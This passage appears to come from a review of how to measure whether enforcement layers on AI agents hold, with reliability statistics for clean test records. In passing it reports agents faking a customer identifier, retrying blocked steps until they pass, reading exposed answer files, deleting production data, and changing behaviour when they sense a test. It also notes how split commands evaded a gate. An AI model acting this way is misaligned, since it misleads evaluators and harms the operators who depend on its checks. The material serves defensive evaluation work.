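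In one run without a verifier, an agent completed its task unsafely but still received full marks. The customer did not want to share personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345, and the tool accepted this. Sah and colleagues propose using ordinary code to reject any identifier that does not appear in an earlier tool result, but they did not test this.

The extra planning and checking multiplied the amount of text the models processed by between 2.0 and 2.8. For these two models, the study gives little evidence that adding a verifier improves the whole system. It also does not show that reliable blocking prevents safe completion, because the blocking it tested was unreliable.

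What the software does after blocking a step can also affect the result. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) gave seven models procedures to follow and ran each model 360 times under each of three settings. Compared with no intervention, blocking a wrong step with a warning improved compliance for five of the seven models, even though an agent could get the step through by repeating it. Ending the run after repeated violations was the worst setting for four models, because the agent could no longer recover.

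### A thousand trials without a false block

Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested an enforcement layer for a simulated robot arm on a mobile base and report no false blocks. The layer checks each request against permissions, forbidden zones, restricted objects and requirements for human approval. It also monitors the robot's movements and manages recovery from failures.

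In each of 1,000 trials, a program randomly picked one of six robot abilities and one of four environments. It made about half of the requests unauthorised. Real operation might take years to produce as many unauthorised requests. The layer blocked 490 of the 507 unauthorised requests, missing 3.4 percent, and allowed all 493 authorised ones.

Like the new layer, a set of simple fixed rules produced no false blocks, although it blocked only 59.5 percent of unauthorised requests. The researchers' versions of two published filters also produced none, and they blocked exactly the same share of unauthorised requests as the new layer. Since even crude rules never stopped a permitted request, the trials probably contained few permitted requests that resembled forbidden ones. Qin and colleagues similarly attribute the lack of false blocks to structured descriptions of each ability and to the simulation's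 "well-separated policy boundary", and they expect false blocks in real deployments.

Some of the other results depend heavily on numbers the researchers chose. The layer detected 61.3 percent of the violations that arose while the robot was moving. But whether the layer detects a violation is random in the simulation, with a probability set by a sensitivity parameter. Raising that parameter to its maximum increased detection to 96.4 percent, and neither figure measures how well a real sensor would perform.

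The experiment supports the claim that the mechanism enforces its rule. A separate set of ablation runs showed that the layer needs both of its checks before a movement starts. The full layer blocked 97.2 percent of unauthorised requests, compared with 50.9 percent without the first check and 56.7 percent without the second. But the random requests did not come from an agent pursuing a goal, so the trials cannot show how an agent would respond to being blocked.

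### Twenty-three risky actions, all stopped

Taneja and Weber (2026), in *Scan the Skill, Govern the Action*, used a live agent to study skills, which are folders of instructions that people share for agents to install. They chose 54 that a public registry's security scanners had all cleared, but whose instructions included an action that many organisations forbid an agent to take unattended. A typical example is downloading a script and running it immediately.

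An agent running Claude Sonnet 5 had up to four turns to install each skill and confirm that it worked. An enforcement layer, called the gate, checked every command before it ran. The agent worked in disposable containers, so its commands could have real effects without putting anyone's computer at risk. It issued at least one command for 53 of the skills and attempted a forbidden type of action in 23 of them. The gate stopped all 23. Because there were so few cases, the 95 percent confidence interval for the gate's success rate is wide, from 85.2 to 100 percent.

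Letting commands run seems to have been important. In an earlier experiment, the agent attempted such an action for only four of 54 skills. Taneja and Weber think this was mainly because its commands did not execute, so it spent its turns working out whether its tools worked and never reached the installation.

The perfect score supports the claim that the mechanism enforces its rule, but it is weak evidence that the gate recognises every risky command. The measurement script took each command's type from the gate's own output, so the 23 commands would not have included a risky one that the gate misclassified as ordinary. The gate also always stops a command that it has classified as one of the risky types.

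Taneja and Weber tested recognition more directly. They checked 50 of the gate's holds by hand and found that it had classified 49 correctly. They also rewrote risky commands in ways that kept the same effect, and the gate recognised 44 of the 59 rewrites. It missed all three that downloaded a script in one step and ran it in another, because it examines each command separately.

Taneja and Weber decline to give a single false-positive rate because whether an interruption was unnecessary depends on what the operator would have allowed. Their gate holds an action for review until the operator has approved that type of action often enough, so it is meant to hold unfamiliar commands, even harmless ones. The experiment produced 170 interruptions, or 3.2 per skill. An operator willing to let ordinary commands run unattended would have had 25, or about 0.5 per skill.

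There is good reason not to give a single false-block rate for the gate, since each operator decides what is permitted. Qin and colleagues could count false blocks because their simulation specified in advance which actions were permitted. For an operator with a stated policy, a false-block rate would still be worth measuring.

### Replaying the same action under different rules

Agents behave differently from one run to the next, which makes the effect of a constraint harder to see. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by recording 3,456 proposed actions from three models and replaying each one under different checks. This comparison isn't possible in live operation, because once an action has changed a database, it can't be rerun from the same state under a different check.

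The experiments concern records that change after an agent reads them. Suppose an agent sees that a copy of some data has passed validation and proposes to put it into use. Before the change takes effect, someone may update an audit field, which is harmless, or the data may fail a new validation, which makes the action unsafe. One check blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. Another blocks it if that record has a new version number. A third blocks it only if the conditions that make the action safe no longer hold.

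The researchers also tested the checks on a real PostgreSQL database with scripted actions. When they replayed the models' proposals, the three ranked in the same order.

| The check blocks the action if | Harmless changes that led to a block | Safe completions, all scripted cases |
|---|---|---|
| Anything has changed | 100% | 29.0% |
| The record's version has changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A safety condition no longer holds | 0% | 74.4% |

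None of the three let an unsafe change through under the conditions the rules covered. They would have scored equally on a test that counted only unsafe changes, although one allowed more than twice as many safe completions as either of the others.

In the replay, the version-number check let unsafe changes through in 4.9 percent of cases when it relied on the number that the model had written in its proposal. Models sometimes wrote the wrong number, which could match the record's new version by chance. No unsafe changes went through when the check relied instead on the software's own log of what the agent had read.

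Zheng and colleagues then created five hazards that the safety conditions did not cover. All five got past the check on those conditions, even though it had enforced its rule perfectly. This is direct evidence on whether the rule prevents the harm, and here it did not, because the rule was incomplete.

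## Why a benchmark figure can differ from reliability in use

Reddy and colleagues' coded checks helped agents complete more simulated airline tasks. A real airline that installed the same checks might see a larger gain, or none. Its customers would make different requests, its software would keep changing, and it might not count the same outcomes as failures.

### The mix of demands

Suppose an agent completes 99 percent of routine tasks and 80 percent of hard ones. Its overall success rate depends on how many of its tasks are hard:

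| Where the agent works | Routine tasks | Hard tasks | Calculation | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 50% | 50% | 0.50 × 99 + 0.50 × 80 | 89.5% |
| User A | 98% | 2% | 0.98 × 99 + 0.02 × 80 | 98.6% |
| User B | 30% | 70% | 0.30 × 99 + 0.70 × 80 | 85.7% |

The benchmark figure implies 105 failures in every 1,000 tasks. User A would see about 14 and user B 143, so the benchmark overstates the failure rate for user A and understates it for user B.

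Users who know their own mix of tasks can correct for this by reweighting the scores, as the table does, if the benchmark reports each kind of task separately. Zhao cites an evaluation in which GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading-comprehension questions and 55.2 percent on another. Changing only the assumed mix of the two sets substantially changed its estimated reliability. The mixes were illustrative, so none of the resulting estimates describes a real user.

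Reweighting cannot correct for kinds of task that the benchmark leaves out. Suppose 1 percent of user A's tasks are of an untested kind and replace routine ones. The tested kinds contribute 97.6 percentage points of success, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 97.6 to 98.6 percent. That range may be acceptable for a booking agent. But if an enforcement layer must miss no more than one forbidden action in 10,000, and 1 percent of those actions are of an untested kind, it could miss all 100 of them. No score on the other 99 percent would show that the layer meets its target.

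A benchmark can also test a demand in only one form. Zhao cites experiments in which the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, a model from 2023, varied by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats with the same meaning. Estimating the effect of format in use would require knowing which formats people write.

### Simulated customers and real ones

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) replaced τ-bench's simulated customer with 451 people recruited online to play the role in the same 165 tasks. The agent, which ran on GPT-5.2, and the scoring program stayed the same. The agent succeeded in 63.6 percent of conversations with people. The study also tested 31 models as the customer, and the agent succeeded more often with most of the general-purpose ones than with people, at a rate of up to 77.8 percent.

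The simulated customers were more polite and cooperative than real people. About 29 percent of people's messages were short, compared with 1 percent of GPT-4o's. People also gave less information at once and complained more when things went wrong. Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulators create an "easy mode" for the agent. However, the agent succeeded less often with the four models trained specifically to imitate users or human behaviour than it did with people. The researchers attribute this to these models' difficulty in following complex role-playing instructions.

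*UserProxyBench* (2026) suggests that early disclosure alone may explain little of the gap between simulated and real customers. Its tests used the same GPT-5.5 agent throughout, and the agent's average score ranged from 0.644 to 0.796 depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers' most common fault was revealing information too early. When this happened, the agent's pass rate fell by about 4 percentage points on average, although one might expect it to rise. Straying from the customer's goal was much rarer but lowered the pass rate by about 52 points.

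Zhou and colleagues' participants also disagreed with the scoring program. Of the conversations that the program failed, they judged 70.6 percent to be successful, and of those that it passed, they judged 33 percent to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Neither verdict is a perfect test of whether a constraint held. A customer who talks an agent into a forbidden refund may be happy with the outcome, while the program may reject a valid solution that differs from its reference answer.

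The participants were playing a role and came from one mostly English-speaking US population. Someone trying to recover their own money might push harder, so the gap could be larger in real use.

For a check in ordinary code, these differences mainly affect P(x), the frequency of each demand, rather than F(x), whether the check fails on it. The airline cancellation check reads only the proposed tool call and the booking record, so the customer's tone doesn't change its result. But a furious customer may lead the agent to propose forbidden cancellations more often. A benchmark result for the check should therefore carry over to real use better than the agent's success rate.

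### Testing to find faults and testing to estimate failure rates

Zhao distinguishes debug testing, which is used to find failures so that developers can fix their causes, from acceptance testing, which is used to check whether a system meets a stated standard under its intended use. Zhao compares the two to driving practice and a driving test. An instructor makes a learner repeat difficult manoeuvres, while an examiner follows a protocol meant to resemble ordinary driving. A learner may therefore stall more often in lessons than on ordinary journeys.

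Taneja and Weber's test of rewritten commands is a debug test. Their gate missed about a quarter of the commands, a result that helps a developer decide what to fix next. The test did not measure how often agents write commands in those forms, so the share of risky commands the gate would miss in use could be higher or lower.

Counting the faults that testers find can be just as misleading, as Adams's figures for IBM software illustrate. A system in which testers found ten faults that each surface about once every 5,000 years could still be more reliable than one in which they found none but missed a fault that surfaces every five years.

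This reasoning assumes that people run into faults by chance. An attacker who learns of a fault that ordinary use would trigger once in 5,000 years can trigger it today. A determined search for faults is therefore more informative than a failure rate under ordinary use when a constraint is meant to stop prompt injection, but the failure rate matters more when the constraint is meant to catch an agent's own mistakes. Many constraints serve both purposes, so they need both kinds of test.

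A single set of tests can sometimes serve both purposes. Testers can run failure-prone cases more often than they occur in use, then give them less weight when calculating the overall rate. The half-and-half benchmark could work this way for user A, with weights of 98 and 2 percent. The method works only if the weights are accurate and every kind of demand the user will meet had some chance of being selected for testing.

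### What an average hides

Two agents can both score about 60 percent on a single run of a 100-task benchmark and still call for different treatment. Suppose the first always succeeds at the same 60 tasks and always fails the other 40. An operator can keep it away from those 40, for instance by withholding the tools they require. If the second has a 60 percent chance of success on every task, there is no such group of tasks to exclude.

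*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures outcome consistency, meaning how consistently an agent succeeds or fails when it repeats a task. Each task's score is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the overall score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds on some tasks and always fails on the rest scores 1, while an agent that succeeds in 60% of runs on every task scores (2 × 0.6 − 1)², or 0.04.

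Outcome consistency is one of the study's twelve metrics, which cover consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. The researchers tested 15 models released by OpenAI, Google and Anthropic between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used τ-bench and GAIA, a set of 165 assistant tasks that involve web browsing, file handling and multi-step reasoning. Each agent attempted each task five times. In further runs, the researchers reworded the instructions, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed the format of tools and data. They also asked the agents how confident they were in their answers, and used a language model to look for rule violations.

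Accuracy rose much more than reliability. In the final results on Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 16.7 to 80.0 percent and the overall reliability score from 0.69 to 0.87. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench but barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Most agents handled failing tools well, but some did noticeably worse when an instruction was reworded. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

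The size of the reliability gains depends partly on how reliability is scored. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and an agent can be highly consistent by failing every time. The least accurate agent in the table scored 0.80 for outcome consistency. Weak agents therefore start with fairly high reliability scores, which leaves less room for improvement than there is in accuracy. The average excludes safety so that good typical behaviour does not hide rare but severe violations.

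In *New Paper*, a post about an earlier draft that covered 14 models, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan note that extending the trend in a straight line would bring agents to full reliability in three years. They don't expect this, because they think going from 90 to 99 percent will be about as hard as going from 99 to 99.9 percent. They also fixed their list of metrics before running the experiments, so the results could not influence which metrics they chose.

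The study gives good reason to distrust a single average, but its evidence also comes from benchmarks. The researchers chose the 20 percent fault rate rather than measuring it in a working system. They argue that their metrics could have given early warning of real incidents, including Replit's database deletion, but they made this connection after the incidents and did not test the agents involved. They also used only one software set-up for each benchmark, so the results can't show which architectural constraints make an agent more reliable.

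Errors in a benchmark can distort these measurements too. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found mistakes in the other 24. Agents were more accurate on these 26 tasks than on the full set, and their confidence matched their results better. On the full set, an agent that confidently gave the right answer could be marked wrong and also penalized for overconfidence.

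### What changes after the test

Benchmarks usually hold the software and data fixed. Rabanser and colleagues point out that in use, operators migrate databases, services change the format of their responses, and developers update tool libraries. Zhao recommends tying any reliability claim to a particular version of the service, including its model, prompts, filters, permissions and routing. A change to any of these, to the users, or to the method of judging failures may require a new assessment.

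Permissions matter especially for architectural constraints because they can determine whether a check runs. In Xia and colleagues' tests of OpenCode, once an operator's "always allow" answer was saved, later edits skipped the policy check, even though the plugin had not changed. A benchmark that starts every task from a fresh installation would not detect this.

Changes elsewhere can also weaken an enforcement layer. Suppose the layer blocks a list of named operations, including every known way to delete a volume, and the hosting company adds a new one. The layer would miss this violation because the new operation is not on the list. A layer that permits only named operations would block any new operation, which could stop a forbidden action that nobody had foreseen but could also stop a legitimate one.

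Models may also behave differently when they can tell they are being tested. Researchers at Princeton University found that the file paths they gave to agents contained the name of the benchmark, GAIA, which effectively revealed the test. Each task's input file also contained the correct answer. The software passed only one field of that file to the agent, but the agent could read the directory that held the whole file. In many other cases, agents went straight to websites that hosted the answers. The researchers fixed all three problems before publishing their final results.

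Like the token in the PocketOS case, the exposed answer file was something the agent could read but nobody had meant to give it. The file also makes a benchmark score harder to interpret, because an agent working for a customer has no answer key to find.

A check written in ordinary code gives the same verdict on a given action whether or not the agent suspects it is being tested. But an agent that suspects a test may propose fewer forbidden actions, so the check would have fewer to block than in real use. If the check is a language model, its verdicts could change as well.

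### How rarely studies reach real operation

Testing systems where people use them would remove many of these doubts, but few researchers do so. *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* (Neubauer, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 66 peer-reviewed studies of language models for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. Four reported a short pilot deployment in a real building with measured results, and none reported sustained or repeated use under routine conditions. The review rated three of the systems as close to ready for industry to adopt and the other 63 as suitable only for research.

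A benchmark result may hold only for the kind of equipment the benchmark covers. One of the reviewed systems uses a version of GPT-3.5 trained to diagnose equipment faults. Training raised the model's accuracy on a standard benchmark from 29.5 percent to nearly 100 percent. Accuracy stayed above 98 percent on new data from the same kind of equipment, air handling units, but the model needed separate training for chillers and for the units that regulate airflow to individual rooms.

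A single reviewer classified the 66 studies, and the search covered only English-language papers in one index. The review would therefore miss a system that a company runs without publishing a paper about it. Its count shows that researchers have published little field evidence, but it does not measure how many systems are in use.

Even a study from a live system may not measure the outcome that matters. Wu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Rely on Language Models to Orchestrate Services*, reviewed 39 studies of language models that help to manage cloud services. They separate where a test took place from what it measured, as these examples from the review illustrate:

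| System | Where the evidence comes from | What the study measured |
|---|---|---|
| LLMSched | Records from production computer clusters | Quality of proposed schedules |
| ARM | A controlled testbed | Whether the agent's actions restored the service |
| RCACopilot | Microsoft incident data, with one component in long-term production use | Diagnosis of the causes of incidents |

RCACopilot has the most realistic setting, but its component in production only collects diagnostic information. ARM changes the system and checks whether it recovers, but only in a testbed. Most of the production evidence in the review concerns diagnosis and alerts, so it cannot show how safely a model would act on a live service.

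A benchmark result can depend heavily on which outcome is measured. A system called AIM wrote repair procedures that completed 71.9 percent of their tasks, but only 25 percent of its attempts fixed the fault. Similarly, counting the actions that an architectural constraint blocks is different from checking whether the harm occurred. Wu and colleagues also found that studies rarely tested the control process against deliberate attacks, such as poisoned monitoring data.

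The shortage extends beyond buildings and cloud services. *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (Ge, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 355 papers on how to build and maintain agents and found that controlled evaluations were common, while evidence from real engineering work or sustained operation was more limited.

### When a benchmark can support a claim about use

Zhao argues that a benchmark can still support a claim about reliability in operation if its tasks match the intended use, or if someone can justify the connection between them. The assessment also needs a clear definition of failure and a statistical estimate that includes its uncertainty, whether or not the test is called a benchmark.

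Zhao gives the example of a model that answers customers' billing questions but cannot change their accounts. The operator would accept a version only if it could be 95 percent confident that fewer than 2.5 percent of billing-dispute conversations end in a serious failure, such as giving wrong billing advice or revealing private account details. Test conversations would follow the mix of requests these customers actually make, and the result would apply only to that version and those customers.

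Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing many agents on tasks with simulated customers, then repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each area with real people. If the agents keep the same ranking, the simulated comparison becomes more credible. The simulated success rates could still be wrong, so an operator that needs a particular rate would have to check it separately.

Researchers dispute whether this approach can work for a whole agent. Zhao's proposal mainly concerns language-model services, and nobody has yet validated the full procedure. Rabanser and colleagues argue that the classical definition of reliability does not yet transfer to agents, partly because an agent may encounter web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed in advance. Without a stable operational profile, testers have no defined set of situations to sample from.

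An enforcement layer is often easier to assess than the agent it guards. Its inputs are the agent's proposed tool calls, which the operator can log. If the agent has five database operations, the operator can count how often it proposes each one, draw a sample, and have experts decide which calls the layer should have allowed. A layer that guards a command line is much harder to assess this way, because the agent can write almost any command. Limiting an agent's tools therefore makes its behaviour easier to test as well as control.

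A sample from the log can still miss important demands, because the log contains only the calls that reached the layer. If the layer checks only database commands, a deletion sent to the hosting company, like the one at PocketOS, would not appear in the log or in a benchmark built from it.

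## How much failure-free operation supports how strong a claim

Suppose an operator logs every call that reaches an enforcement layer, has experts check a random sample, and finds no failures. The failure rate is probably low, but it may not be zero. A layer that fails on one call in 500 still has a 37 percent chance of handling 500 calls without a failure. A clean record therefore supports only an upper limit on the failure rate, and that limit depends on how many calls the experts checked.

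### The limit after n clean demands

Let p be the probability of failure on each demand. If the demands are independent, the probability of seeing no failures in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would have only a 5 percent chance of occurring:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so for large n the limit is close to 3/n.

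| Demands without a failure | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | 13.9% |
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 500 | 0.60% |
| 2,995 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 299,572 | 1 in 100,000 |

A limit of 1 failure in 10,000 demands is a common target for safety software. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) uses it for Safety Integrity Level 4, the strictest level in the international standard IEC 61508. A single failure raises the number of demands needed to support this limit from about 30,000 to about 47,400.

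The 95 percent means that if p were above the limit, a record this clean would occur less than 5 percent of the time. It does not mean that p has a 95 percent probability of being below the limit.

### Only some actions test the constraint

Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 actions, of which 20 are forbidden, and the layer stops all 20 and allows the other 9,980. Setting n to 10,000 gives a limit of 0.03 percent on the rate of all errors, counting both missed violations and wrongly blocked actions. But the layer could miss a violation only on the 20 forbidden actions. For the missed-violation rate, n is therefore 20 and the limit is 13.9 percent, so a layer that misses one forbidden action in eight could have produced this record.

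The larger figure matters if the agent changes. With 20 forbidden attempts in every 10,000 actions, a miss rate of 13.9 percent would let about three through. A new model that made ten times as many attempts would get about 28 through the same layer. At the original rate of attempts, the operator would need about 15 million actions to collect the 29,956 forbidden attempts that support a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the miss rate.

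Only permitted actions count when estimating the rate of false blocks. Qin and colleagues' simulated robot arm made 493 permitted requests and none were blocked, which puts the upper limit on that rate at about 0.6 percent for requests like those in the simulation.

Counting forbidden attempts from the layer's own verdicts would leave out every violation the layer missed, as in Taneja and Weber's test of their gate.

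### When demands are not independent

An agent whose command is blocked may retry it 19 times. If the layer that blocks it is ordinary code and nothing else has changed, the 20 attempts amount to one test of that layer. Zhao warns that this kind of dependence can make 2,000 observations far less informative than 2,000 independent trials.

A standard correction from survey statistics shows how large the loss can be. Suppose the 2,000 observations come from 100 conversations with 20 demands each, and that outcomes within a conversation have a correlation of 0.3. The effective sample size is

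2,000 / (1 + (20 − 1) × 0.3) = 2,000 / 6.7 ≈ 300

The upper limit on the failure rate then rises from 0.15 percent to about 1 percent. If outcomes within a conversation were always identical, the sample would be equivalent to only 100 independent demands, and the limit would be 3 percent. The operator cannot estimate the correlation from a clean record, because it contains no failures that could cluster. They have to estimate it from earlier failures or similar systems, or assume a cautious value.

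Salako and Zhao show that if an assessor doubts that tests are independent, more failure-free tests can eventually reduce the confidence they support. In their example, the assessor is 75 percent confident before testing that some software fails on at most 1 in 100,000 demands, and the requirement is at most 1 in 10,000. If the assessor is certain that the tests are independent, each clean test raises confidence that the software meets the requirement. If the assessor allows some chance that failures and successes cluster, the lowest confidence consistent with those beliefs rises at first and then falls, because a very long clean run starts to suggest that all the tests were easy or that the oracle was missing failures.

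If the software might be fault-free, confidence does not collapse in this way, but it can still reach a ceiling. Salako and Zhao consider a reactor protection system that an assessor is 70 percent confident is fault-free. If the assessor also gives a 10 percent probability that outcomes cluster, their formula caps confidence at about 87.5 percent, however long testing continues. A few isolated failures can even raise confidence in the long run, because they are evidence that outcomes do not cluster.

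These are worst-case results, and an assessor with good reason to trust the tests can support a stronger claim. The results suggest that after a certain point, an operator would learn more from checking the oracle and varying the demands than from extending the failure-free run.

### After a fix or a new version

Software rarely stays the same for 30,000 demands, because developers usually fix the faults that testing reveals. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, explain why discarding the old record after a fix and counting again from zero is less cautious than it looks. They draw on a 1997 analysis by Littlewood and Wright, in which the goal is a 99 percent chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. If every failure rate is equally likely at the outset, 4,602 demands without a failure are enough.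 Restarting after a failure would require another 4,602. Keeping the failure in the record, and assuming that the fix changed nothing, requires 9,229 demands in total, including those before the failure. If the failure came early, that is almost twice as much further testing as restarting would require.

A fix can also make software less reliable. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that there is no limit to how much harm a bad fix can do, and that the only apparent way to gain confidence in a fix is to run the software for a long time afterwards.

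A new rule changes which actions the constraint layer stops, so the old verdicts may no longer apply. A new model or prompt leaves a coded check unchanged, but the agent may then propose different actions, or write the same forbidden action in a form that does not appear in the record of past operation. If so, the record is still accurate for the earlier mix of actions, but the agent no longer proposes that mix.

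### Why testing cannot establish the lowest failure rates

Civil aviation has long required fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Littlewood and Strigini note that this requirement is not absurd, because a system that just met it would still have about a 10 percent chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. They asked how much testing it would take to show that software meets the requirement.

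For an observer with no prior knowledge, they calculate that after t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for some time without failure has an even chance of running that long again without failure. Showing a median time to failure of a billion hours would therefore take a billion failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years. By the same reasoning, after 1,000 failure-free hours, an operator can be 95 percent confident only that the next 53 will also be failure-free.

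Finding and fixing faults does not remove the need for long testing. The faults that cause frequent failures tend to appear first, so each further improvement takes proportionally more testing. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time by the 40th failure was 22 times the estimated mean time to failure. By the 130th failure, the estimate had more than tripled, but the total testing time was 70 times the new estimate.

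Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reached a similar conclusion at NASA in the same year. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission and calculated how long testers should expect to wait for a single failure:

| Copies under test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
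| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock examined how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their reliability. According to Salako and Zhao, they used a US rate of 1.09 fatality events per 100 million miles. By the zero-failure formula, a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95 percent confidence that its rate is no higher. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour. Any significant software update in that time would make it unclear whether the earlier miles still count.

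Combining several moderately reliable safeguards does not easily get around these limits, because it is hard to show that they fail independently. Two checks that each miss one violation in 1,000 would together miss only one in a million if their failures were independent, but Butler and Finelli show how hard independence is to establish. Suppose three versions of a program each fail once in 10,000 hours, and a vote among them hides any failure that occurs in only one version. If two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably reveal no joint failures. Someone who then assumed independence would predict a system failure about once in 33 million hours, more than 300 times too optimistic.

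Experiments give good reason to doubt the assumption that failures are independent. Butler and Finelli cite a study by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are difficult for everyone. Two enforcement checks that read a command's text could likewise miss the same unusual wording. A text check and a safeguard that withholds a credential are less likely to fail together, although an operator would still need evidence of that.

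### How far the limits apply to enforcement layers

Most operators of AI agents are not trying to show a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours. Butler and Finelli also identify an exception that applies to many enforcement layers. When a system rarely receives demands but testers can run each one quickly, testing can cover years of use in a short time. In their example, a system that receives ten inputs a second needs over a million years of testing, while one that receives one input a day needs about 1.3 years if each test takes a tenth of a second. They set such systems aside because aircraft controls do not work this way. A coded check on database deletions may well work this way, and testers could run 30,000 forbidden calls in 50 minutes at a tenth of a second each.

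Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, so confidence now depends more on whether the test software and the oracle that judges the results are trustworthy. For an enforcement layer, the hard part would be finding 30,000 forbidden calls that resemble those an agent will really make, and labelling them correctly, because a test that repeated the same deletion command 30,000 times would be almost worthless.

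Littlewood and Strigini also argue that the lowest failure rate anyone can justify depends on the system and the available evidence. Their earlier paper is often read as setting that limit at 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000, but they object that they never set such a number. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) similarly argues that measuring software reliability is possible in at least one meaningful case but is unlikely to be practical in every case.

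Designers can instead reduce how reliable a component needs to be. According to the 1993 paper, guidelines for British nuclear power did not allow designers to assume a failure probability lower than 1 in 10,000 for safety-critical software, so they added separate safety mechanisms. Railway's 48-hour window for undoing a deletion has a similar benefit, because a missed violation does less harm if someone can reverse it. The operator can then accept a higher miss rate, which takes fewer demands to demonstrate.

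### Adding evidence from before the test

The zero-failure formula uses no information about a system except its test record. If an enforcement check is only 50 lines long, its main property has been proved, and outsiders have reviewed it carefully, it seems wrong to treat it like an unknown program.

Bayesian methods can include such evidence. They start with a prior, a probability distribution over the possible failure rates, and update it with the test results. But few assessors could defend one exact prior. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Bishop and colleagues introduced in 2011, requires only a few statements that the assessor can justify. It gives the least favourable result across all priors consistent with those statements.

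Take the assessor who is 75 percent confident of a failure rate of at most 1 in 100,000 and needs a rate of at most 1 in 10,000. The least favourable prior puts 75 percent of the probability at exactly 1 in 100,000 and the other 25 percent just above 1 in 10,000. After n independent demands without a failure, Bayes' rule gives the confidence that the requirement holds as

0.75 × 0.99999^n / (0.75 × 0.99999^n + 0.25 × 0.9999^n)

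This reaches 95 percent after about 20,500 demands. The number depends heavily on the starting confidence:

| Confidence before testing that the rate is at most 1 in 100,000 | Clean demands needed for 95% confidence in 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 32,700 |
| 75% | about 20,500 |
| 90% | about 8,300 |

The formula without a prior required 29,956 failure-free tests, although its 95 percent figure means something different. Strong prior evidence can therefore make most of the testing unnecessary, but weak prior evidence does not reduce it at all.

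The method is just as demanding when prior beliefs are vague. In the earlier case, 4,602 failure-free demands were enough if all failure rates were equally likely. When Salako and Muhammad kept only three probabilities from that prior and allowed the rest to be as unfavourable as possible, the requirement rose to 46,861. With some weaker statements of prior belief, no amount of later success can support the claim after a single failure.

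The strength of the claim then depends on where the starting confidence comes from. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that an observer who wants to establish a median time to failure of a million hours, but can test for only 1,000 hours, must essentially believe in the million hours before testing starts. They also doubt that a good development process can justify such a belief. If a method has succeeded in all of n past projects, and nothing else is known, the expected chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2), or 90 percent after eight projects.

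An enforcement check's small size is probably the better source of confidence in it. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini argue that finding and removing faults, or proving their absence, is evidence that software may be perfect, not evidence for any particular failure rate. Perfection is a plausible claim for 50 lines of code that compare a path with a list, but not for a language model acting as judge.

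### Testing the rare cases more often

Operators can also get more from each test with importance sampling, the statistical name for testing failure-prone cases more often and reweighting the results.

Suppose that 99 percent of forbidden calls use a standard form, which a proof shows the layer always blocks, and the other 1 percent use unusual forms. If testers run 299 of the unusual calls and the layer blocks them all, the limit on its miss rate for those calls is 1 percent. Since they make up 1 percent of forbidden calls, the limit for all forbidden calls is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000. Random sampling would have needed 29,956 forbidden calls to support the same limit.

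The reduction in testing depends on the proof as much as on the sampling. Without the proof, the testers would also need a very large sample of standard calls to rule out rare failures among them. The limit also depends on the weights. If unusual forms actually make up 5 percent of forbidden calls, the limit is five times higher.

### Carrying a record over to a new version

Discarding the evidence from 30,000 demands every time a developer changes a line of code would be wasteful. Salako and Zhao describe work by Littlewood and colleagues (2020) that uses conservative Bayesian inference to keep part of that evidence. If the assessor has grounds for some confidence that the new system is no worse than the old one, or that the same system is no worse in its new environment, the old record supports a claim about the new situation in proportion to that confidence.

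After some changes to an enforcement layer, developers can have strong grounds for applying the old version's record to the new one. If the new version only adds operations to a list of blocked ones, it will stop everything the old version stopped, so its missed-violation rate cannot be higher on the same demands, although its false-block rate can. Developers can also replay the logged calls through both versions and examine every difference. If they rewrite the code that reads commands, however, the new version may miss violations that the old one caught.

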